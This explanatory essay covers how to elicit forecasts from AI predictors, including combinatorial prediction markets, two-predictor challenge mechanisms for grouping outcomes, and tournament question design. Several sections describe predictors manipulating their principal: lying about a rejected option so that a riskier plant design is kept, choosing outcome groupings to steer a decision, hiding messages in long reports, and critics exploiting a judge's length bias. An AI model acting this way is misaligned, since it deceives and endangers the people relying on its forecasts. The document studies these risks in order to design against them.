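Questions about each of three events and each pair of them leave the probability that all three happen unknown. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the three events could be that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that both land the same way up. Each event has a 50% chance, and knowing whether one happened doesn't change the chance of either of the others, but knowing whether any two happened determines whether the third did.

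The same thing could happen at the plant. Suppose it has a third safeguard, an alarm, which also has a 10% chance of failing. Suppose also that any two of the safeguards have a 1% chance of failing together. The table shows three joint distributions that fit these figures.

| Number of failures | All three never fail together | Fully independent | Whenever two fail, so does the third |
|---|---|---|---|
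| None | 73% | 72.9% | 72% |
| Exactly one | 24% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exactly two | 3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

Every question about one or two of the safeguards has the same answer in all three columns. An operator who saw that each pair was independent and multiplied the three probabilities could therefore underestimate the risk of a triple failure by a factor of ten. Asking about pairs is still useful, because the answers lower the upper bound on that risk from 10% to 1%.

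### Why rare combinations are hard to score

The principal can score a conditional answer only when the condition occurs. If the valve fails in one emergency out of ten, the operator needs about 1,000 emergencies to score 100 answers about what happens when it fails. If two safeguards fail together in 1% of emergencies, the operator needs about 10,000 to score 100 answers about whether the third also fails.

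The operator could instead ask before every emergency how likely both safeguards are to fail. It could then score every answer, but the predictor would have less incentive to be accurate. Suppose the predictor doesn't account for the shared power supply and treats the failures as independent. It answers the conditional question with 10% when the true probability is 55%. Under the Brier rule, this error adds an expected penalty of 0.2 points when the valve fails, or 0.02 points per emergency on average. If the operator asks whether both will fail, the predictor gives 1% when the true probability is 5.5%, which adds only 0.002 points. The average penalty is therefore ten times as large for the conditional question, even though the operator can rarely score it. The logarithmic rule is better suited to rare events and makes the average penalties more nearly equal, at 0.063 for the conditional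 question and 0.050 for the joint one.

The combinations that are hardest to score are often the ones that matter most. The plant has two safeguards so that a single failure will not cause an explosion, so the first joint failure that could be used to score a forecast could also cause an explosion. The operator can get evidence sooner through drills, such as cutting the power and checking both safeguards, but only if someone has thought of the power supply as a possible common cause of failure.

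### Markets that price combinations

Ordinary betting markets also treat related questions separately. Chen and colleagues point out that at a racetrack, bets on a horse to win do not directly change its odds of finishing in the top two, although logically they should. A combinatorial market keeps one joint distribution for all the events and lets people bet on any combination of them.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the best-known design, which Hanson invented. A program called an automated market maker publishes the current forecast, and anyone can change it. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With stakes of $100, raising an event's probability from p to x pays 100 × ln(x/p) dollars if the event happens.

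Suppose the market treats the two safeguards as independent, but an electrician knows that they share a power supply. She raises the market's estimate of the chance that the shutdown will fail if the valve does, moving it from 10% to 55%. If both safeguards fail, she gains $170. If only the valve fails, she loses $69, and if the valve works, she breaks even.

Her bet does not change the market's estimate of a 10% chance that the valve fails, or its estimate of the chance that the shutdown fails if the valve works. Hanson calls this property modularity, and proves that only the logarithmic rule guarantees it when there are three or more outcomes. Modularity lets specialists correct the relationship they understand without changing estimates of things they know nothing about.

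The market's sponsor pays for the difference between the first forecast and the last, however many people trade in between. If a market on ten events starts with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 1,024 = $693. With ten separate markets, the sponsor could lose up to $69.30 on each, for the same total. More generally, Hanson shows that including the combinations doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum expected cost, because the uncertainty about a set of events is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties about each one.

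### Why the prices are hard to compute

A bet on one combination of events can change the prices of many others, and the market maker must work out all these changes. Chen and colleagues prove that this calculation is #P-hard, even if people can bet only on whether at least one of two events will happen, or only on whether both will. #P-hard problems are at least as difficult as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves every such problem quickly.

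The proof uses the market to count the combinations of events that meet a list of requirements, each of which is that at least one of two events must happen. This count is hard to compute, even though it is easy to check whether a given combination meets every requirement. The market maker gives each combination a weight and prices it at its share of the total weight.

With ten events, someone could buy enough of the bet on each requirement to multiply the weight of every combination that meets it by 1,024. Afterwards, a single combination that meets every requirement outweighs all the combinations that miss at least one, combined. The person can then calculate the total weight from the prices and use it to work out how many combinations meet the whole list. A fast way to set prices would therefore also be a fast way to count those combinations.

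*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends this result to some other kinds of market maker. But hardness proofs describe the worst case, and *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) suggests that modern optimization software may handle typical cases. *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2008) says that implementation is easy for up to millions of numbers, which is enough for about 20 yes-or-no events. A principal with ten questions can therefore compute the probability of every combination, but will have difficulty scoring the rare ones.

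Larger markets can avoid most of the calculation by storing only the direct links between events in a Bayesian network. Suppose ten safeguards share a power supply and their failures are otherwise unrelated. Specifying the full joint distribution of these eleven events takes 2,047 probabilities. The network needs only 21, which are the chance of a power cut and each safeguard's chance of failing with and without one. But the network is accurate only if it includes every direct link. If two of the safeguards also shared a faulty sensor and the network left this out, it would underestimate how often they failed together.

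### What DAGGRE and SciCast achieved

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded two large trials of Hanson's design. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first, DAGGRE, covered world events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month. Users could, for example, suppose that Syria would use chemical weapons and then change the estimated chance that foreign armies would fight there. *Combo Markets, Live!* (on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias) explains that the site limited which conditions users could attach to a question, to keep its Bayes net simple enough for exact calculation.

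Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. Users could link questions, but had to invest more when a link required more computation. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) report in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that their methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000.

Their software also reduced the money tied up in conditional bets. Suppose someone bets that the shutdown will fail if the valve fails, and also bets that it will work if the valve works. Only one of these bets can count, so the market needs to hold only enough to cover the larger of the two possible losses.

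The evidence on accuracy is thinner. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy, 2012) reports a promising case from DAGGRE, on whether Greece would leave the European Union by 1 June 2012. A small network combined the market's forecasts of whether Germany would vote to eject Greece and whether Greece would withdraw. The network's average Brier penalty was 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for the market's direct forecast, even with its probabilities held to the same 1% minimum as human forecasts. But Greece stayed, so any method that gave lower probabilities would have looked better on this one question.

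SciCast collected 130,000 forecasts from 10,000 participants in 540 days, according to *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018). On a scale where a coin toss has an average error of 0.5, its error was 0.3, or 0.1 when the best forecasters could win prizes. The top 15 participants each received $2,250 in shopping credit and the next 135 each received $225, according to *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015). Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions during the prize period.

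The two projects showed that software can keep hundreds of linked forecasts consistent while thousands of people change them. Their accuracy figures are much weaker evidence of the links' value, because a comparison with coin tosses does not show how the same people would have done with separate questions. SciCast closed after it lost its main IARPA funding, according to Wikipedia.

### How a joint question can reward a dangerous answer

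A principal can get a joint distribution from one AI predictor without using a market. But if the principal acts on the answer, the score can give the predictor a stake in whether the events happen together.

Suppose the plant's operator can give the two safeguards separate power supplies. Each safeguard would still fail 10% of the time, but the failures would be independent, so the chance that both fail would drop from 5.5% to 1%. The operator asks what will happen under each option, chooses one and scores the forecast for that option. The table shows an honest predictor's expected Brier penalty for three ways of asking the question.

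| What the operator asks about each option | Penalty with a shared supply | Penalty with separate supplies | Option that suits the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the valve fail? Will the shutdown fail? | 0.18 | 0.18 | Either |
| Which of the four combinations will happen? | 0.26 | 0.33 | Shared supply |
| Will both fail? | 0.05 | 0.01 | Separate supplies |

The first form gives the predictor no reason to lie, but the honest answer is 10% for each safeguard under either option, so the answers do not help the operator choose.

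An honest answer to the joint question would give the operator the information it needs. But linked failures are easier to predict, so the predictor does better if the operator keeps the shared supply. As in the intensive-care example, the predictor can bring this about by lying about the option that the operator then rejects. Here, it can claim that separate supplies would make a double failure more likely. This lie raises the expected loss from explosions by $4.5 million.

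The logarithmic rule creates the same incentive. If each event's own probability stays the same, an honest predictor's expected logarithmic score for the combinations is worst when the events are independent. This follows from the same mathematical fact that lets Hanson's sponsor add combinations at no extra cost.

Joint questions have other disadvantages when the predictor has influence. A joint question about just two events has four possible outcomes, and no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more. The report is also longer, so it can hide a longer message. Ten separate probabilities in whole percentages can carry at most 67 bits, while a joint distribution over the same ten events can carry about 480, even if it is also limited to whole percentages.

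Separate questions are still not safe in general. A predictor can misreport one event to influence another if its reward depends on both. Even if both answers are honest, an operator who multiplies them as if the events were independent may leave the shared power supply in place.

The third form, "will both fail?", avoids much of the conflict. It asks for the one figure the decision depends on, and it has only two outcomes, so the principal can use a scoring rule that keeps the error small. It also gives the predictor a reason to favour separate supplies, because a 1% risk is easier to predict than a 5.5% risk. This works because the operator wants an unlikely event to become even less likely. If a double failure were already more likely than not, the predictor could score better by making it certain.

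The scoring penalty gives a predictor little incentive to work out the exact risk, since the Brier rule deducts only 0.002 points for saying 1% when the truth is 5.5%. The operator also has to know which combination of failures to ask about. Two safeguards have only one such combination, but ten have 1,013 combinations of two or more failures, and nobody may have thought to include the dangerous one.

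## Choosing which outcomes to group together

The chemical plant's operator had to know which combination of failures to ask about. A predictor with more information about the plant could choose the outcomes instead, but it would then also decide what to leave out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) studies how to reward predictors for leaving out only details that don't affect the principal's decision.

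In their example, a company must choose between keeping its old software and deploying a new system. The company gives each of four outcomes a value.

| Outcome | Value | Probability with the old software | Probability with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The expected value is 7.6 for the old software and 7.45 for the new system, so the company should keep what it has.

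Suppose the company asks only about success and failure. The honest answers are a 70% chance of success with the old software and 75% with the new system. The company does not know how these figures divide up, so it splits them evenly. That makes a success worth 9.5 and a failure worth 2.5, and the new system now looks better. Both answers are true, but they hide that most of the old software's failures are minor and most of the new system's are major.

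| What the company asks about | Old software | New system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 7.6 | 7.45 | Keep |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.9 | 7.375 | Keep |
| Success, failure | 7.4 | 7.75 | Deploy |
| Nothing (all outcomes in one group) | 6 | 6 | Keep, because ties go to the old software |

There are 15 ways to group four outcomes. Eight of them lead the company to keep the old software and seven lead it to deploy the new system, so a predictor that could choose the groups could get either decision without lying.

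### Why more detail can mislead

The last two rows of the table show that a little information can be worse than none. This seems to contradict a classic result in David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). One source of information is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with it. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, this is true exactly when adding randomness to the first source's signal can produce the second's. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) calls this garbling and notes that it can never raise expected utility in any decision. A coarse forecast is a simple garbling of a detailed one, because it can be produced by adding up the detailed forecast's probabilities.

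Blackwell's result concerns the average over everything a source might report. If the company initially considers every set of probabilities equally plausible, it is right to split each group's probability evenly among its outcomes, and asking about success and failure will improve its choices on average. It was unlucky with this particular pair of systems. But if a predictor picks the groups after seeing the probabilities, a bad result may not be due to chance. The company can rely on the average improvement only if it fixed the groups beforehand or allows for the predictor's reasons for choosing them.

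*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) describes how one forecaster can be at least as useful as another for every decision about broad categories, yet less useful for some decision about the detailed outcomes. This can happen even when the second forecaster has information only about the categories. A company that picks a forecaster by its record on success-or-failure questions may therefore pick the wrong one for a choice that depends on the kind of failure.

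### Two targets

Blackwell's comparison covers all possible decisions and leaves out the effort of reading a long report. Hudson and colleagues consider a single decision and look for the simplest grouping that serves it. They define two types of grouping to aim for, which can be called settled and adequate.

A grouping is settled if no further detail would change the principal's choice. In the software example, the simplest settled groupings have three groups, such as success, minor failure and major failure. A grouping is adequate if it leads to the choice the principal would make with full information, even if some partial detail would change that choice. The simplest adequate grouping here is a single group, because the company then keeps the old software by default, which is also what it would choose with full information.

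Hudson and colleagues show that the simplest adequate grouping is at least as good as the simplest settled one for a principal that cares only about results and the effort of reading. But the company that receives a single group learns nothing about either system, so it cannot notice if the predictors made a mistake. With a settled grouping, the principal at least sees the considerations that the decision depends on.

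Neither target guarantees categories that make sense to people. If simplicity means having few groups, two other settled groupings are as simple as the sensible one, and one of them puts "exceeds target" and "major failure" in the same group.

### Why one predictor is not enough

Suppose the new system instead had a 75% chance of exceeding its target and no chance of merely meeting it. Its expected value would be 7.75, so the company should deploy it. But with three groups, the forecast would still be 75% for success, 5% for a minor failure and 20% for a major one. The company would keep the old software and never find out how the new system would have performed.

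Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward for a single predictor can guarantee either target for every possible decision. For some decisions no detail matters, so the best report puts all outcomes in one group, and the reward must give that report the highest score. But the report is always the same, because the chance that something in the group happens is always 100%. A predictor can therefore give it even when the details matter and still get the highest score.

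The proof assumes that the principal cannot write its decision procedure into the reward. A principal that could do so could work out for itself which groupings to reward.

### The second-opinion mechanism

Two predictors can check each other. In the simplest version, both know the full forecast, and the principal could look it up, but studying it would take a lot of effort. One predictor, the proposer, reports a grouping of outcomes. The other, the challenger, either repeats it or splits some of its groups further. The principal then decides what it would choose under each grouping.

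Every grouping has a simplicity score S between 0 and 1. If the choice stays the same, the proposer receives

2 × S(proposer's grouping) − S(challenger's grouping).

If the choice changes, the proposer loses another 4 points. The challenger's score is always the negative of the proposer's. The table applies these rules to the software example, with a simplicity of 1 for one group, 0.67 for two, 0.33 for three and 0 for four.

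| Proposer's grouping | Challenger's best reply | Effect on the choice | Proposer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Separate success from failure | Keep becomes deploy | −2.67 |
| Success, failure | Separate minor from major failures | Deploy becomes keep | −3.00 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | Repeat the grouping | None | 0.33 |
| All four outcomes | Repeat the grouping | None | 0 |

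The proof works backwards from the challenger's move. If some extra detail would change the choice, the challenger adds it, because the 4 points outweigh any loss of simplicity. If no extra detail would change the choice, adding detail only lowers the challenger's score, so it repeats the proposal. The proposer foresees this and reports the simplest grouping for which no extra detail would change the choice.

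These rewards depend on the principal's choice and not on how the software performs, so neither predictor gains from steering the company towards the more predictable system.

### The rebuttal mechanism

To obtain an adequate grouping, the principal gives the proposer another turn, in which it can split the challenger's groups further. The proposer's score now starts from

4 × S(proposal) − 2 × S(challenge) + S(rebuttal).

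If the challenger changes the choice and the proposer changes it back, the proposer gains 4 points. If the final choice differs from the one under the original proposal, the proposer loses 8. The challenger's score is again the negative of the proposer's.

Suppose the proposer reports a single group. The challenger could separate success from failure, which would make the company deploy the new system. But the proposer would then separate minor from major failures, and the company would return to the old software. The challenger would lose 7 points this way but only 3 by repeating the proposal, so it keeps the single group.

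The challenger could defeat a single group if the new system had the 75% chance of exceeding its target. Separating "exceeds target" from everything else would lead the company to deploy, and no further detail would reverse that choice. The proposer would get −4.67 points. More generally, a challenge succeeds only if the proposer cannot undo it. When full information supports the original choice, the proposer can always undo a challenge by revealing everything.

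### When the predictors also supply the probabilities

Often nobody has a full forecast to simplify, so Hudson and colleagues extend the second-opinion mechanism to have the proposer report both the groups and their probabilities. The challenger can either give its own probabilities for the same groups or split the groups and give probabilities for the new ones. If it splits them, the proposer must also forecast the new groups. The principal acts on the most favourable forecast it has received, and Hudson's zero-sum scoring makes the predictors compete on accuracy too.

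A predictor might still misreport a probability to change the principal's choice and collect the 4 points. To prevent this, the principal multiplies the accuracy scores whenever the two final forecasts lead to different choices. The multiplier is large enough that lying against an honest rival loses a predictor more points than changing the choice could gain. Both predictors therefore report honest probabilities for the chosen option, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

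The multiplier is 8 divided by the smaller of the two predictors' expected leads in accuracy. If they forecast a yes-or-no outcome under the Brier rule and differ by 10 percentage points, each expects a lead of 0.01, so the multiplier is 800. If they differ by 1 point, it is 80,000. Such large multipliers never arise in equilibrium between predictors with identical beliefs, but two real forecasters who honestly disagreed by one point could face very large stakes.

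### Revealing parts of a digit

Hudson and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A model chose which pixels to reveal, and a separate neural network, the judge, had to identify the digit from them. Revealing pixels groups together all the images that match on those pixels, so revealing fewer makes the grouping coarser.

A single model played both roles. On each turn, it saw the latest set of pixels, with no memory of earlier turns, and proposed a new set. It earned points for simplifying the set and for adding pixels that changed the judge's answer, and it lost points if the next turn's additions changed the answer again.

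After training, the model revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge identified 98.6% of the digits correctly. When the model had to choose one set of positions for two images, it revealed 54.3 pixels, and the judge got both digits right 97.2% of the time. In one run, the model first learned to reveal more pixels, then cut too many, then restored what the judge needed.

The groupings could remain unsettled even when accuracy was high. In a separate test, the researchers added up to 32 pixels one at a time, picking those that changed the judge's answer most. Only 40.7% of the sets withstood these additions and also matched the judge's answer for the whole image. Stricter training raised the share to 90.6%, but the average set grew from 31.4 to 71.5 pixels. With two images, the strictest training produced no small sets.

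The results also depended on the judge's weaknesses. On smaller images, about 78% of the sets survived a search for pixels that would overturn them, but this fell to 34% when the researchers did not train the judge to resist misleading selections of pixels. All the pixels were genuine, so a judge can be misled even by challengers that reveal only true information.

### Choosing tests for a weaker judge

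The other experiments used short programming problems. A language model saw two solutions to the same problem and proposed unit tests, which are checks that run a program on a particular input. A judge used the results to decide which solution was better. Each set of tests groups together the programs that pass the same tests, so adding a test makes the grouping finer.

Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 tests on average when the researchers simply asked for some. Insisting on a short list reduced this to just under two, but made the tests less useful to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which couldn't see the code. Prompts that explained the second-opinion or rebuttal game gave better combinations of brevity and accuracy. With a description of the rebuttal rewards, for instance, the model proposed 2.5 tests on average, and the judge chose correctly 86% of the time. But the model made only the opening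 move, with no challenger and no reward, so the result shows that describing the game works well as an instruction but doesn't test whether its incentives work.

Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models with the rewards themselves. Each judge was a copy of the model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The table shows the results on new problems. The judge's accuracy was measured on pairs in which one solution was clearly better.

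| Model | Tests proposed, before → after | Judge's accuracy, before → after | Unusable answers before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 4.0 → 5.0 | 86% → 78% | 3% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.2 → 2.5 | 95% → 89% | 14% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.0 → 3.3 | 92% → 91% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.1 → 1.8 | 94% → 85% | 95% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.4 → 3.6 | 93% → 95% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.2 → 3.1 | 95% → 94% | 38% |
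| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 4.1 → 2.3 | 94% → 90% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.5 → 2.6 | 95% → 93% | 47% |

Five models learned to propose significantly fewer tests. Granite 3B, the smallest model, proposed more, and the two largest Nemotron models barely changed. Hudson and colleagues suggest that Granite 3B was too weak to learn the game and that the most capable models had little left to learn.

The paper describes accuracy as nearly flat, and only Nemotron Nano's drop was statistically significant. But accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, so training probably removed some useful tests along with the redundant ones. Nemotron Nano and Qwen 35B-A3B had two of the largest reductions in tests, but their baselines are weak because they gave almost no usable answers before training. Granite 8B is the clearest case of a large reduction, and its judge lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy.

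### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proofs require both predictors to have the same information. Suppose only the proposer has information showing that the new system's failures are mostly major, while the challenger predicts that four in five are minor. The proposer can report only the chances of success and failure. The challenger agrees with the 75% chance of success and predicts that the company would still deploy the new system if it saw minor and major failures separately. The challenger therefore leaves the failures in one group, so the company deploys the wrong system and the proposer earns extra points for simplicity.

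Hudson's earlier post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes an extreme case of the accuracy contest, in which one predictor has no information and always rates every outcome equally likely. Its score is constant under a symmetric rule, so subtracting it doesn't cancel the better-informed predictor's incentive to favor a predictable result. Hudson doubts that any scoring rule can guarantee honesty between predictors with private information, but conjectures that repeated public forecasts might bring their beliefs together. Using two copies of one model avoids the imbalance, but neither copy will propose a category for a fault that the model has no information about.

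Competition between predictors can also fail when they have an outside interest in the decision. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, allowing rebuttals can lead the experts to reveal the full truth. If both predictors have their own reasons for wanting the company to deploy the new system, they may leave the failures in one group.

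The predictors must also know how the principal would choose under any grouping. Hudson and colleagues think the principal has no reason to hide this, and suggest training an AI model to predict the principal's choices so that the principal doesn't have to judge every grouping. But a person may not have a stable rule for choosing. The company might take the mere mention of "major failure" as a warning, or lose track of a list of 50 outcomes. The mechanisms are designed to produce the choice the principal would make with full detail, even if that much detail would confuse it. A challenger gives up at most 1 point of simplicity and gains 4 for changing the choice, so it would still gain from a long list that changed the company's choice only by confusing it.

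Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker judge. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for longer than it did without a critic, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a rebuttal made up for this. Hudson and colleagues' challenger can only split categories, so it has less scope for rhetoric than a critic that writes free text.

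A challenger also has to be able to find the detail that matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is more accurate than the judge would be alone. The search gets harder quickly as the number of outcomes grows, since just ten outcomes can be grouped in 115,975 ways. If the challenger repeats a proposal, the principal cannot tell whether the grouping is settled or the challenger missed a flaw.

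### Fixing the categories in advance

A principal can avoid these difficulties by choosing the categories itself before anyone makes a forecast. The predictor then cannot choose among the 15 groupings to get the decision it prefers. It also cannot use the choice of groups to send a message, which for ten outcomes could hold almost 17 bits on top of the probabilities. If the principal fixes two categories, it can also use a scoring rule that keeps the error caused by the forecast's influence small, whereas the simplest settled grouping in the software example needs three categories.

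The drawback is that the principal has to know which differences between outcomes matter. In this example, a company that always asks about success and failure will deploy the wrong system, no matter how honest its predictor is. Even asking about all four outcomes might be too coarse if "major failure" covers both a day without service and the permanent loss of customers' records.

The company could also combine the approaches by fixing the distinctions it already knows it cares about, such as minor versus major failures, and letting two predictors compete only over whether to split those groups further. A predictor could then no longer hide major failures by grouping them with minor ones, and a challenger with information about the risk to customers' records would still be rewarded for reporting it if that would change the decision.

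## What forecasting tournaments have learned about question form

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organiser ranks them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. Entrants can rarely influence the events they forecast, so tournaments reveal little about manipulation. But they do show how much accuracy is lost when answers are coarse, and how much an honest person's forecast depends on how the question divides the outcomes.

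### Why tournaments prefer yes-or-no questions

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story as an example of the harm vague wording can do. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) argues that tournaments address the problem by requiring numerical probabilities for specific events.

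An organiser can score probability forecasts only if judges later agree on what happened. "Will the bank get into trouble?" is too vague for that. A tournament would ask something like "Will depositors withdraw more than 10% of the bank's deposits in a single week before 30 June, according to the central bank's figures?" The threshold, deadline and named source leave little room for disagreement. Because the question has only two possible outcomes, a single probability is also a complete forecast.

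IARPA, which funded DAGGRE and SciCast, also sponsored a series of geopolitical tournaments from 2011. Forecasters typically predicted whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, or whether China's growth would exceed a given rate in one quarter. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, because the organisers needed outcomes while the tournament was still running. The organisers also asked only about future events. But a government may care more about the next twenty years, or about an uncertain fact in the present, such as whether a country is already building a weapon.

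A precisely worded question can also fail to capture the concern behind it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute turned experts' concerns about AI into questions that judges could resolve. One concern was that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or meet one of several similar tests. Stopping 4% of voting-age citizens from taking part would not be enough on its own.

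The question writers looked for such failures in both directions, including cases where the answer would be "yes" even though nothing worrying had happened. They also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with a nearly certain answer, because decision-makers usually learn little from the outcomes of such questions.

### What rounding costs

Many official bodies still prefer words or broad categories to percentages. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from the IARPA tournaments. They divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier penalties. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

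The table shows how much the penalty rose on the average question, with the median question in brackets. The superforecasters were the top 2% of entrants each year.

| Categories | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal | 15% (10%) | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3 equal | 6% (4%) | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 equal | 0.5% (0.2%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
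| 7 unequal, from official US guidelines | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6% (2%) |

Rounding forecasts into broad categories hurts the best forecasters most because they are often confident and right. If a predictor's 98% forecasts come true 98% of the time, its expected Brier penalty on them is 0.02. Rounding to two categories changes 98% to 75%, which adds 0.05 and more than triples the penalty. A calibrated 70% forecast also becomes 75%, but this adds only 0.0025 to a penalty of 0.21.

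The superforecasters' averages exaggerate the loss from rounding, because a penalty close to zero can grow by a huge percentage and still be small. The medians better represent a typical question, but still show a large loss with two or three categories. By a separate statistical test, the average superforecaster needed about 11 categories before rounding stopped measurably reducing accuracy.

The last two rows matter to a principal that limits a predictor's answers to make hidden messages harder to send. Both scales have seven possible answers, so each answer carries at most 2.8 bits, but the official scale loses far less accuracy. Its end categories cover only the lowest and highest 5% of the range, where a rounding error does the most harm relative to the original penalty. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems score just below the typical superforecaster, so the right-hand column is probably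 the best guide to how much accuracy the principal would lose.

Rounding occasionally improves forecasts. When ordinary forecasters gave a probability in the highest or lowest of the seven equal categories, rounding it to that category's midpoint reduced the median Brier penalty by 0.5% and the median logarithmic penalty by 7.5%. These forecasters were often overconfident, and the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes confident errors. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every category.

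Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts afterwards, so their study does not show how people would have answered if the tournament had offered only a few categories. The Brier rule would still reward honesty on such a scale, because a predictor limited to a list of midpoints gets its best expected score by choosing the one nearest to its belief.

### Credit for near misses

When the possible answers to a question are numerical ranges, the ordinary Brier rule ignores how close a wrong answer was. Suppose a tournament asks whether China's growth will be below 4%, between 4% and 5%, between 5% and 6%, or above 6%. One forecaster gives these ranges probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. Another gives them 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. If growth turns out to be above 6%, the squared errors add up to 0.94 for both, although the first forecaster expected higher growth.

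The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced a remedy in 1969, the ranked probability score. It converts the forecast into a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each boundary between ranges, and adds up their Brier penalties.

| Question (the answer to each is yes) | First forecast | Penalty | Second forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is growth above 4%? | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Is growth above 5%? | 70% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.49 |
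| Is growth above 6%? | 20% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Total | | 0.74 | | 1.38 |

An honest forecast of the four ranges implies an honest answer to every row, so it has the lowest expected total, which makes the rule proper. The principal can also give some boundaries more weight, for example if growth below 4% would trigger a debt crisis.

Near-miss scoring changes which futures a predictor with influence would prefer. If growth is equally likely to fall in either of the two middle ranges, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 under this rule. If the lowest and highest ranges are equally likely instead, the penalty is 0.75. The ordinary rule gives 0.50 in both cases. Near-miss scoring therefore adds an incentive to steer events away from a future that could go to either extreme. A principal might welcome that, but the predictor would still gain most from making any one range certain,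 even the worst one.

### How the list of outcomes changes the forecast

The rules described so far assume that a forecaster has a belief and decides what to report. But the way a question describes the outcomes also seems to affect what people believe.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, people tend to judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident", though both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that spelling out the parts of an event raises its judged probability, and that spelling out the alternatives lowers it. People's probabilities added up to 100% when there were only two possibilities, but with more, the separate probabilities of an event's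 parts tended to add up to more than the probability of the whole. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 1,000 similar banks would fail instead of how likely one bank is to fail.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, forecasts were biased towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes eliciting probabilities from others, were still susceptible.

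In a simple model, the forecast is a weighted average of the person's belief and an equal share of the probability for each listed option. If someone believes a bank has a 10% chance of closing and gives the equal share a weight of 20%, their forecast depends on how many options are listed.

| Outcomes listed | Equal share | Forecast that the bank will close |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% |
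| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% |

A principal could use this pattern to correct the forecasts. If it asks the same question with two outcomes and then with four, the equal share falls by 25 percentage points and the forecast by 5, so the equal share has a weight of 20% in the forecast. Removing its effect from either answer gives the original belief of 10%. The correction works only if the person gives equal shares the same weight both times, which is uncertain, especially if they remember their first answer.

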